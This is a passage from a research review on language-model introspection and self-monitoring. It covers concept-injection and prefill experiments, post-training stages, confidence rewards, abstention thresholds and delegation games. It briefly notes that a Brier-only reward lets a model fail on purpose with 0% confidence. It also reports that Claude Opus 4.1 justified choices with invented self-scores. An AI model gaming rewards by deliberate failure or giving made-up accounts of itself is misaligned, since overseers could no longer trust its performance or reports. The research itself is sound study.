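A model's ability to report which words are its own would be better evidence. Developers can prefill an assistant's answer, meaning they write the start and let the model continue. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* showed Claude models an unrelated sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a word such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the models typically said the word was an accident. Injecting a vector for bread into the activations before the prefilled word made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely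 to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Injecting it after the word had no similar effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had inserted the opening. The model usually answered yes. When they replaced its stored representation of the question with one computed from "Describe haggis", it no longer reported a prefill. The replacement had this effect in all five subject areas they tried. The part of the replacement along the model's representation of surprise did not affect the report, so the report relies on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

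G. and Lindsey interpret the stored representation as the model's intention, but it also represents what the user asked, and anyone who believed the question was about haggis would not be surprised by an answer about haggis. The original detection is harder to explain that way, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. To flag it, the model would need some information about what it would have said. But this experiment tested only a fully trained assistant, so it cannot show which stage of training produced the ability.

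### Whether RL can join separate skills

An incentive for a skill matters only if training can build that skill. Yue and colleagues found that RL mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) identified a condition under which RL seems to do more.

Cheng and colleagues invented biographies of fictional people, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and divided the facts into two groups. A small Qwen model had to memorise one group and read the other in its prompt. Some questions required facts from both groups. For instance, to give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might read who the editor was and recall the rest. They trained one copy with SFT on recall and reading separately and another on the combined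 questions.

| SFT on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The copy trained on the combined task had largely memorised the kinds of question it had seen, and further training with RL barely improved it. The same RL greatly improved the copy that had learned the skills separately, including on relations absent from its training questions. Copies that did not start with both skills generalised less well.

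Self-monitoring could arise in this way if it combines simpler skills. A base model might have a signal of its likely errors and separately know how to decline a question, and RL might join the two. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Their successful copy also answered about a quarter of the hardest questions before RL began, so the combined behaviour was already within its accessible support. They argue from tests with repeated attempts that RL still did more than amplify that behaviour. Either way, the signal has to exist before RL can use it, and on this point their result agrees with the elicitation view.

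### How concept injection works

Concept injection offers a more direct test, because researchers know what they changed inside the model. In the original experiment, the researcher made a vector for bread by recording Claude's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The researcher then told Claude to expect injected "thoughts" on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On those trials, the researcher multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer while Claude processed the question and wrote its answer.

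The prompt is worded the same whether or not a concept is injected, so a correct report cannot come from a cue in the question that any reader could see. Such cues are the main difficulty with studies of "I don't know". For a trial to count as a success, the model also had to report the injection before it named the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from noticing that it was writing about bread.

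Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the production models made no false reports in 100 trials without injections. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors also worked on 9 of 100 trials, but only at a much greater strength. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none scored above zero once the researcher subtracted these false reports.

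The paper sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not be inferred from the model's own earlier words. Fourth, the model must represent the state *as* a state of its own, rather than just being inclined to say the word "bread". The paper offers only indirect evidence for this last criterion. A model that was merely inclined to say "bread" would have no obvious reason to answer yes when asked about injected thoughts, so some further step must lead to that answer.

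### What the models detect

An independent attempt to replicate the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, had no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did find detection in that model, using 821 concepts. The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The failed replication tested two concepts at layers 70 to 100, and Lederman and Mahowald found detection weakest at layer 70, where it occurred in 4.3% of coherent answers, compared with 31.7% at layer 30. The failed replication also required the model to name the concept, which Llama did correctly at most 12.9% of the time in the larger study. The replication's use of a compressed copy of the model may have mattered too.

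Lederman and Mahowald mainly found that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. When Qwen3 235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concept, as they should have if the models had partial access to it. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones could take more than 40. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the concept much less. The correct names therefore seem to come mostly from the injected vector continuing to influence the model's words.

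In their controls, Qwen also tended to answer yes to strange questions under injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At one layer and strength, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same settings, it reported its own injections more often, so this tendency does not fully explain those reports. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier taken the gap between first-person and third-person reports as evidence of direct access to internal states, but they withdrew this interpretation after longer first-person prompts lowered detection just as the third-person prompt had.

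A model that notices something unusual may not be noticing anything about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are both true on every trial with an injection. To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even after instructions that explained the difference. The researchers conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. They also require more than accuracy, because a simple rule that reports an alteration whenever activations grow unusually large would detect many injections, and they would not call that monitoring.

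Such a rule would be a very crude form of self-monitoring under the broader definition used here for animals, because it uses information about processing to guide a report. But a model that cannot tell odd prompts from odd activations has a serious limitation, because it cannot report whether the problem is in what it read or in its own processing.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about 14 open models, proposes an even simpler explanation. Injection may weaken whatever preference a model has between yes and no, so a model that would otherwise firmly deny an injected thought sometimes says yes. The post measured these preferences from the models' output scores and found that, on average, injection shifted them no more for the question about injected thoughts than for questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Where the right answer was a confident yes, injection often pushed the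 model towards no. Models were also no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was unrelated.

The models varied widely around this average, with some moving much further on the question about injections and others much less. The tests also covered many layers and strengths at which injection may never produce detection. The result is strong evidence that a shift towards yes is not enough to establish detection in an untested model. It does less to explain models that detect injections on a third of trials and hardly ever say yes to unrelated questions.

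### When detection appears in training

If detection were only a side effect of disturbing the network, it should be present in base models too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of ordinary trials and on about 40% of trials with an injection. The post-trained model made no false reports on ordinary trials, and its detection rate exceeded its false-report rate by 38 points. It detected some concepts every time, such as garlic, and others never, such as silk. (The absence of false reports held for trials numbered 1 to 10. A prompt that began "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report apples.)

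In OLMo-3.1-32B, the change in detection came at the DPO stage. The paper also tested the checkpoint after RL but attributes no further change in detection to that stage. RL's clearest effect in these studies is the wider entropy gap that G. and Lindsey measured.

To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers started from the SFT copy and trained a small set of added weights on 5,000 pairs of answers from Olmo's DPO data. The table gives the detection rate minus the rate of false reports, in percentage points.

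| Further training of the SFT copy | Detections minus false reports |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a drift penalty | −15.6 |

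The model had to learn to favour the better answer over the worse one. Training on the better answers alone did not help, and neither did a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT, also worked, with a score of +8.4. One possible reason is that DPO also discourages plausible but worse answers, such as an unfounded "Yes, I detect a thought" in response to this prompt. The researchers say they did not identify how post-training produces the change.

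The negative scores may result from the grading rather than from models detecting injections and reporting the opposite. Strong injections garble some answers, and the language model grading the answers was told to count garbled ones as failures to detect. A copy that said yes to nearly everything could therefore score below zero without any information about injections. For the same reason, part of DPO's advantage may come from making answers more coherent under injection.

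DPO also explains less of Gemma's ability than of OLMo's. When the researchers applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best result was +4.6, far below the official model's +38.2. Strong detection in Gemma must depend on other data or other stages of Google's training, possibly including RL.

### A default "no" and what removes it

The strongest argument for a new computation comes from inside Gemma. The researchers injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced the effect through later layers, using a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. They found two groups of features. The first, which they call evidence carriers, lies just after the injection and contains hundreds of thousands of features. Each responds more strongly as the injection grows in a particular direction. For example, the features that respond to an injection of granite include one for geological terms.

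The second group, the gates, lies in layers 45 to 61 and pushes the model to answer "No". The main gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injected vector gets stronger, whatever the vector's direction. Evidence carriers suppress this gate, and its activity roughly doubled when the researchers removed the carriers' contribution.

So Gemma's default answer is no, and an injection removes that default. Two interventions support this account. Resetting the gates on injected trials to their values from ordinary trials reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones made Gemma falsely report an injected thought up to a quarter of the time.

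This arrangement is hard to explain as a simple push towards "yes". If a vector pointed towards "yes" in the model's activations, reversing it should push the model towards "no". But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, Gemma reported an injection both for the difference between the two vectors and for its opposite.

According to the paper's abstract, the circuit is absent from base models, but the detailed comparison supports a slightly weaker claim. In base Gemma, the main gate responded much more faintly to injection than in the post-trained model, and two other gates lacked the pattern. No single layer mattered as much to the base model's answers as layer 45 did to the post-trained model's. These results are good evidence that post-training developed the gates. It is less clear whether post-training also developed the evidence carriers, which might exist in the base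 model with nothing to act on.

### Hidden capacity, a lower threshold or a new computation

A defender of the elicitation view can point to how little training was needed. The 5,000 pairs covered ordinary tasks and included no examples of detecting injected vectors. Pairs from any single domain raised the score above zero, from +3.8 for safety alone (barely more than its margin of error of 2.7) to +14.9 for multilingual tasks. It is hard to see how translations or mathematics could teach a model to monitor its activations. On the creation view, only rewards for accurate self-reports should build the ability, but here other rewards were enough.

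Post-trained Gemma also seems to detect more than it reports. Weakening its tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-report rate from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single vector trained to encourage reports had a similar effect on new concepts.

Those figures could mean only that the model needed less evidence to say yes. Signal detection theory can check this, because it separates a subject's threshold from its sensitivity:

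d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-report rate)

The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a detection rate of 63.8% and a false-report rate of 7.3%, d′ is about 1.8. If the threshold rises until the detection rate is 10.8% and d′ stays the same, the false-report rate falls to about 0.1%, which few experiments could distinguish from zero. A lower threshold can therefore account for the whole improvement. The improvement is still evidence of hidden capacity in the finished assistant, because a lower threshold helps only a model that already has a signal.

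A shifted threshold cannot explain the difference between the base model and the assistant. Base Gemma's two rates were almost equal, so its d′ was about zero. Changing the threshold would have raised or lowered both rates together. Post-training must either have created the signal or connected an existing one to the answer.

Prompting can sometimes make that connection without any training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a post-trained Qwen model during one exchange, then stopped the injection and asked about it in the next. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so in practice the model always denied it. But when they translated late-layer activations into words, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% before falling sharply in the last two or three layers. Adding a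 document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the output probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document did more than make the model more likely to say yes in general, because if the model's sensitivity (d′) had stayed the same, a threshold low enough to give 0.8% false reports would have given only about 1% true ones.

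It is unclear why the document helped. In a larger Llama model, it reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. When the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text helped Qwen more than the explanation did. Injection also shifted answers to some questions about common misconceptions by up to 26 points, though it barely changed answers to plain factual questions. Like the capuchins that began to opt out once guessing became riskier, these models show that a usable signal can exist even when it goes unreported. But all of them had been through post-training, so the results don't show when the signal formed.

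Base models are the better evidence for that. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Olmo 3 32B, which had received no post-training, nine numbered sentences, altered the model's activations on one of them, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer, falling to 37.7% when the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0.

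The same study followed the ability through pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. A probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, because later activations depend on earlier ones and so carry information about the disturbance. The model had to learn to use that information in its answers, and for this task it did so during pretraining.

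Finding the altered sentence is easier than detecting an injected thought. The model only has to choose the sentence that stands out most from the other eight, whereas deciding whether anything is wrong at all requires a threshold and a standard of what is normal. The injection in this test was also very strong, at four times the typical size of the model's activations, and came at the very start of the network. Base OLMo's failure on the yes-or-no question is therefore compatible with its success here.

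The experiments support each view only in part. As the elicitation view says, the base model already carries traces of a disturbance and can report some of them. But its answers to the yes-or-no question do not depend on those traces, and in Gemma the gates that create the dependence are weak or missing before post-training. Post-training most likely builds a new link between this existing signal and a report. In OLMo, preference optimisation had built that link before RL began.

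This account would be weaker if base models could already make the link under better conditions. A base model might answer yes 40% of the time because the prompt states that half the trials include injections and the model is continuing a plausible script. Researchers could instead show it two copies of the same passage, inject a concept into one at the layers used for Gemma and OLMo, and ask which copy was altered. They could also keep the yes-or-no question but add examples with correct answers to the prompt, which helped Anthropic's base models judge their own answers. If base models still failed, the case that post-training creates a new computation would be much stronger.

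## The view that post-training teaches rewarded responses and no self-monitoring

The association view holds that a finished assistant may have no self-monitoring. On this view, developers have rewarded the model for stating low confidence on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or for declining them, and it has learned to recognise those kinds. The elicitation and creation views both hold that a finished assistant has some self-monitoring, though they disagree about when it forms.

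Proponents argue that rewarding confidence reports or refusals makes them depend on whatever features predict success, and that features of the question, such as its subject and format, often predict success well. If both claims are true, a model can score well on calibration and discrimination without any information about its own memory or processing.

### What a reward for accurate confidence teaches

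The Brier score is a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and developers can use it in training by giving higher rewards for lower penalties. If a model outputs a confidence of r, between 0 and 1, the penalty is (r − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 80% therefore receives a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model's report depends on some features x, and its answers to questions with those features are right with probability p. The expected penalty is

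p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on r, and it disappears when r equals p. The best report is therefore the probability of being right given x, whatever x is. For example, x could be the subject of the question, its length, or a trace inside the network of whether the model has recalled the answer. The reward favours using a feature only to the extent that it predicts whether the answer is right.

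On a hypothetical test of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, a model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones. It reports only the rate for each question's type, stating 90% on every easy question and 20% on every hard one, so its calibration is perfect. Its expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.125, about half the 0.2475 it would incur by always stating its average of 55%.

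Its discrimination looks good too. With 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones, there are 9,900 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 7,200 of these pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence because it is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question. In another 2,500, the two answers have the same confidence. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 8,450 out of 9,900, or about 0.85.

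Among only the easy questions, or only the hard ones, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. A test for self-monitoring should compare confidence across questions that an observer could not tell apart.

Suppose the model also has a private signal. It retrieves a clear memory on 20 of the 100 hard questions and answers 16 of them correctly. On the other 80, it retrieves nothing clear and answers only four correctly. A model that used this signal would state 80% confidence on the 20 questions and 5% on the other 80.

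| What the stated confidence depends on | Expected Brier penalty | AUROC on all questions | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 55%) | 0.2475 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Type of question | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Type of question and the memory signal | 0.080 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The last row is a problem for the association view, because using the private signal lowers the penalty further. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves in general that more information improves the ideal forecast's expected score, unless it would leave the forecast unchanged. A Brier reward therefore favours self-monitoring wherever self-monitoring adds information. The association view can explain why a model would rely on the question alone only if the model has no usable private signal or training fails to find it. Training could plausibly fail to find the signal when question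 features are easier to learn and bring most of the benefit. In the example, they reduce the penalty by 0.1225, and the memory signal reduces it by only another 0.045.

Statisticians call that last 0.045 grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) defines it as the loss from giving many cases the same estimate when their true probabilities differ. Calibration cannot reveal it, because opposite errors cancel out. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that image and text networks can be well calibrated and still be systematically overconfident about some groups and underconfident about others. But grouping loss shows only that better information exists, and the groups might differ in ways that anyone could see from the question.

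The formula also lets a model avoid the penalty on a hard question by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, because p × (1 − p) is zero when p is zero. Park and colleagues warn that training only for accurate self-reports encourages this. Their reward gives one point for a right answer and another for a yes-or-no self-report that matches the result, so failing on purpose never earns more than an honest attempt.

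### Why the question is often enough

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain how features of a question can predict a model's errors. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the subject alone helps predict whether its answer will be right. The format also helps, because a guess is right half the time when there are two options and almost never when the question is open. Faults in a test can also make errors predictable. If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a predictor can learn to expect errors in subjects where answer keys often have such gaps.

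These features are informative enough that a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, given just the question, could predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. An encoder that small could not have known many of the answers.

In some tests of self-knowledge, the correct answer depends only on the question. Seo and colleagues criticise the SelfAware dataset, which asks models to recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, however much it knows about mountains, so reading comprehension is enough for a perfect score.

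A model probably needs little training to base its replies on a question's topic and form. A base model must already represent both to predict text well, so post-training only has to connect those representations to a reply. If a model learns to report its confidence from a few thousand examples, that fits both the association view and the elicitation view.

### What a penalty for wrong answers does

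Developers can also reward a model for declining, but the usual grading does not. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains, it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gains nothing by declining, as in the $100 test that Jozefowiez and colleagues imagined. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model optimised for such tests may guess every time, whatever signal of uncertainty it has.

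Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one point, 75% needs three and 90% needs nine. (The paper lists a penalty of two for 75%, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

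The model in the example has only its success rates on easy and hard questions to go on. At any threshold between 20% and 90%, it should answer every easy question and decline every hard one. It would then be right on 90% of the questions it answers, compared with 55% if it answered every question, and it would avoid 80 of its 90 errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking a model's accuracy and error rate across many thresholds to see whether it answers only when its chance of being right is high enough. They call this behavioural calibration. The model would do well on this check with no information about any particular answer. At a threshold of 75%, it would score 60 points over the 200 questions, and adding the memory signal would raise its score only to 64.

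Rewarding an animal for declining sets a threshold just as penalising errors does. Adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best on average. Adding t/(1 − t) to each score and then multiplying by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for declining. Penalising errors is therefore equivalent to giving a fixed share of the full reward for declining. Foote and Crystal's rats earned six pellets for a correct press and three for declining, which puts t at 50%. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a betting task in which a large bet won or lost three tokens and a small bet always won one. A monkey should therefore have bet high only when its chance of being right was above two-thirds.

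For a subject that maximises its average reward, penalising wrong answers is equivalent to giving points for "I don't know", so switching from one to the other does not remove the reward confound. Some animal researchers made this switch by no longer rewarding the uncertainty response and relying on time-outs for errors, and developers might likewise hope that penalties are safer. The capuchins evidently did not maximise their average reward, since they responded for food but hardly ever to avoid time-outs. RL for language models comes closer to doing so, because it often scores each answer against the average for its prompt, which cancels out any constant added to every score.

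With animals, however, the experimenter doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies. Hampton, for instance, couldn't know how much his monkeys valued the less attractive pellet relative to a peanut. A developer sets the rewards for a model and can also state the threshold in the prompt and change it from one question to the next. A model that follows a changing threshold has learned more than to decline history questions, since it must compare some estimate of its chance of being right with the stated threshold. But it could still base that estimate on the type of question.

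### Whether a track record is self-knowledge

A critic can object that a model that states its 20% success rate has learned something about its own ability, since another model might get 70% of the same questions right. People count it as self-knowledge when someone admits to being bad with names. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, note that human forecasters improve by recording their predictions and tracking their mistakes, and that language models normally have no such history.

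Other models can use the same history, though. Xiao and colleagues found that a record of a model's past answers helps predict its correctness, and that the model generally predicts this no better than an unrelated model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also reports that, for other kinds of behaviour, an outside model made better use of a model's record than the model did.

The critic can reply that information about oneself need not be private, and that self-monitoring as defined here requires only information about one's own knowledge, memory or processing. A learned success rate could meet that definition, but only in a weak sense, because the model does not check its memory when a question arrives. Suppose developers taught the model the answers to half of the hard questions without retraining its confidence reports. If it relied on its learned success rate, it would still state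 20% for all of them, much as a rat that relied on past rewards would ignore a sudden loss of hearing. If it monitored its memory, it would become more confident about the answers it had just learned.

### People also judge their memory by cues

Another objection is that the association view sets a standard that people fail. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) argued that people infer the strength of a memory from cues rather than reading it directly. He divided these cues into intrinsic, extrinsic and mnemonic. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own processing, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

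In one of his experiments, 24 students studied 70 pairs of Hebrew words and estimated, for each pair, how likely they were to recall the second word when shown the first. They then took a test, and repeated the procedure three more times. The correlation between their estimates and their recall rose from 0.66 in the first round to 0.89 in the fourth, while the correlation between their estimates and how closely the words were related fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

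Koriat then replaced each student's estimates with those of another student. In the first round, these predicted the first student's recall almost as well as the student's own estimates did, with a correlation of 0.63, but by the fourth round the correlation had fallen to 0.58. The students seem to have based their early estimates mainly on the word pairs, as a model would if its estimates reflected only the type of question. With practice they came to use information that other students lacked, which Koriat attributed to privileged access to their own learning and remembering.

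The students' estimates were most closely related to how they had done on the test just before, so they may have relied partly on remembering which pairs they had got right. An observer with their test results could have used the same cue.

Their calibration got worse as their discrimination improved. Over the four rounds, recall rose by about 40 percentage points but their estimates rose by less than 28, which left them underconfident. This is also evidence against direct access, because estimates that directly reflected memory strength should have risen as much as recall. Koriat (2000) later explained the feeling of knowing in the same way, as the product of heuristics that people apply unintentionally.

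Such heuristics can mislead. Ferrigno and colleagues describe an experiment in which people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but recalled both equally well. Their 2017 study adapted this illusion for monkeys, which saw a line drawing, picked it out from four and bet on their answer. The drawings were black in half of the trials and pale grey in the other half. The monkeys made the large bet more often on the black drawings, but were no more accurate with them.

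Ferrigno and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the bets were not just learned associations, because the monkeys lost rewards by relying on contrast. But an association can mislead an animal outside the conditions in which it was useful. The monkeys also bet more on complex and distinctive images, and those features did predict correct answers. A monkey that had learned to bet on striking images might have done the same with high-contrast ones. The illusion is therefore evidence that monkeys don't perfectly maximise their rewards, but much weaker evidence that their bets were not learned associations.

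These findings mean that people or language models that use cues may still be self-monitoring, depending on the kind of cue. Using how easily an answer comes to mind to guide a report fits the definition of self-monitoring, because that ease is information about one's own processing, whereas how closely two words are related is not. The two kinds of cue can be hard to separate. Large print is visible to anyone, but it may affect confidence by making a word easier to process. Similarly, any reader can see an obscure name in a question, but the name may also leave a model with a weak memory signal that the reader can't see.

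### What would count against the view

A defender of the association view could reply that ease of retrieval is also a cue that reward has linked to a response. That reply would apply to any signal researchers found, because every report a network produces depends on its activations. Jozefowiez and colleagues came close to this position when they held that a failure of their model would not count against associative explanations in general. For language models, this position would make the association view impossible to test and leave little difference between it and the creation view, in which training links the model's own state to what it writes.

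The view is testable if it covers only cues that the question provides. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these cues from other information. It treats a model's activations after reading a question as a mixture of public information, which any model could extract from the question, and private information, such as whether this model has retrieved the answer. If only the public information predicts success, another model's activations should predict which questions this model gets right as accurately as its own activations do. The model's stated confidence should also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same public features. If it does separate them, the view is wrong about that model on those questions.

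A negative result is harder to interpret. Models trained on similar text tend to know many of the same facts, so a private signal that one model has recalled an answer may also predict that another model will recall it. Ashuach and colleagues point out that another model's activations may therefore be as predictive as the model's own, even when both models have private information about their own answers.

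## Whether models consult their own states or the difficulty of the question

A model that declines obscure questions may be checking its memory, or it may only recognise that the questions are obscure. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by statistically controlling for apparent difficulty and testing whether the model's choices still correlate with its own success. They have also had a second model make the same prediction from the same information, since it can judge the question equally well but cannot consult the first model's state.

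### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, took the statistical approach with a task modelled on animal experiments. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers for the team as possible. The model never has to state its confidence. The prompt begins with a record of earlier questions that shows how often the teammate was right. If the teammate is right with probability t, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below t, so the teammate's record sets a threshold much as a penalty for wrong answers does.

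Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies on 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In a separate baseline test, Ackerman had recorded which questions each model got right and, for some models, the probability it gave each option.

A plain correlation between answering a question and having got it right would prove little, because both depend on how hard the question is. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure what remains of a relationship once other variables are held constant. With one control variable z, the partial correlation between x and y is

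r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose that choosing to answer and being right have a correlation of 0.4, and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for how easy the question looks, the partial correlation between answering and being right is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2, which is half the original correlation.

Ackerman controlled for several features of the questions. For science questions, these included the field and human ratings of difficulty, and for factual questions, the topic and the kind of answer required. He also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly and controlled for its estimate. This last control may remove too much, because a model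 may give a higher estimate when it easily recalls the answer, and the estimate would then already contain some private information.

With the controls in place, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and delegate the others. But no model's partial correlation exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets, and few models showed the effect on all four. Newer models generally did better.

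Correctness is a demanding test because a model may follow its confidence closely and still be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis using the entropy of the model's baseline answers, a measure of its uncertainty, though he could do this only for multiple-choice questions. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A partial correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the remaining variation, and one of 0.5 explains 25%.

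### How models used the question

Question features, combined with the model's guess about educated people, often predicted delegation as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did, and sometimes better. Models also used these features badly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy at baseline. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. A model that had learned from reward which kinds of question it gets wrong shouldn't make this mistake. The models seem more likely to be relying on a general belief about which questions are hard, which they could have picked up from text written by people.

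Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better member would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. A model could produce such a gain without self-monitoring. The hypothetical model that gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right would score 55% alone on an even mix of the two. If it answered the easy questions and delegated the hard ones to a teammate that gets 55% of both kinds right, the team would score 72.5%.

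Poor results sometimes had causes other than a weak signal. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. Ackerman suspects that this bias explains GPT-5's weak performance, much as a tolerance for risk may explain why capuchins rarely declined. Models were also inconsistent. When they chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice with a made-up score for itself, which was 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

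Hampton's idea of response competition applies here too, since a strong answer may simply outcompete the symbol for delegating. In another version of the task, models first chose whether to answer and saw the question again only if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally persisted in the models tested, so response competition is probably not the whole explanation.

The models did draw on their own uncertainty more in the game than when asked directly. When Ackerman asked them how confident they were, their replies generally followed baseline entropy less closely than their choices in the game had, and followed the features of the question more closely. Three-year-olds show a similar gap between what they do and what they say.

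### Choosing a different answer

A model cannot solve Ackerman's other task, the Second Chance Game, by judging difficulty. It sees a question from the baseline test, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong and it should choose a different one. The earlier answer was sometimes right, and the prompt does not show it. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

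Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so after a neutral message that their response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes its answer with probability n after the neutral message and c in the game, its score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game scores 0.5. The best models achieved about half of the possible improvement.

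A model could also raise its score without predicting itself. It might choose at random, pick an option it had ranked low, or make its choices noisier. If it chose at random, it would do no better than chance on the questions it had originally got wrong. If it picked low-ranked options, its new answer would not usually be the option it had ranked second at baseline. Noisier choices would have higher entropy.

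GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often in the game and passed all three checks on both multiple-choice sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed all three on the science questions when it answered without reasoning first. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers more often and favoured their second choices, but their entropy rose, so added noise could explain their results.

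These checks do not exclude another explanation. Anyone who hears that an answer was wrong may suspect the obvious answer, and the neutral message does not prompt that suspicion. Suppose hearing that an answer was wrong makes a model divide the odds of its leading option by four. An option at 90% falls to 69% and still leads. An option at 50% falls to 20%, and a runner-up that started at 30% rises to 48% and overtakes it. The model would therefore switch to its second choice mainly when it had been unsure.

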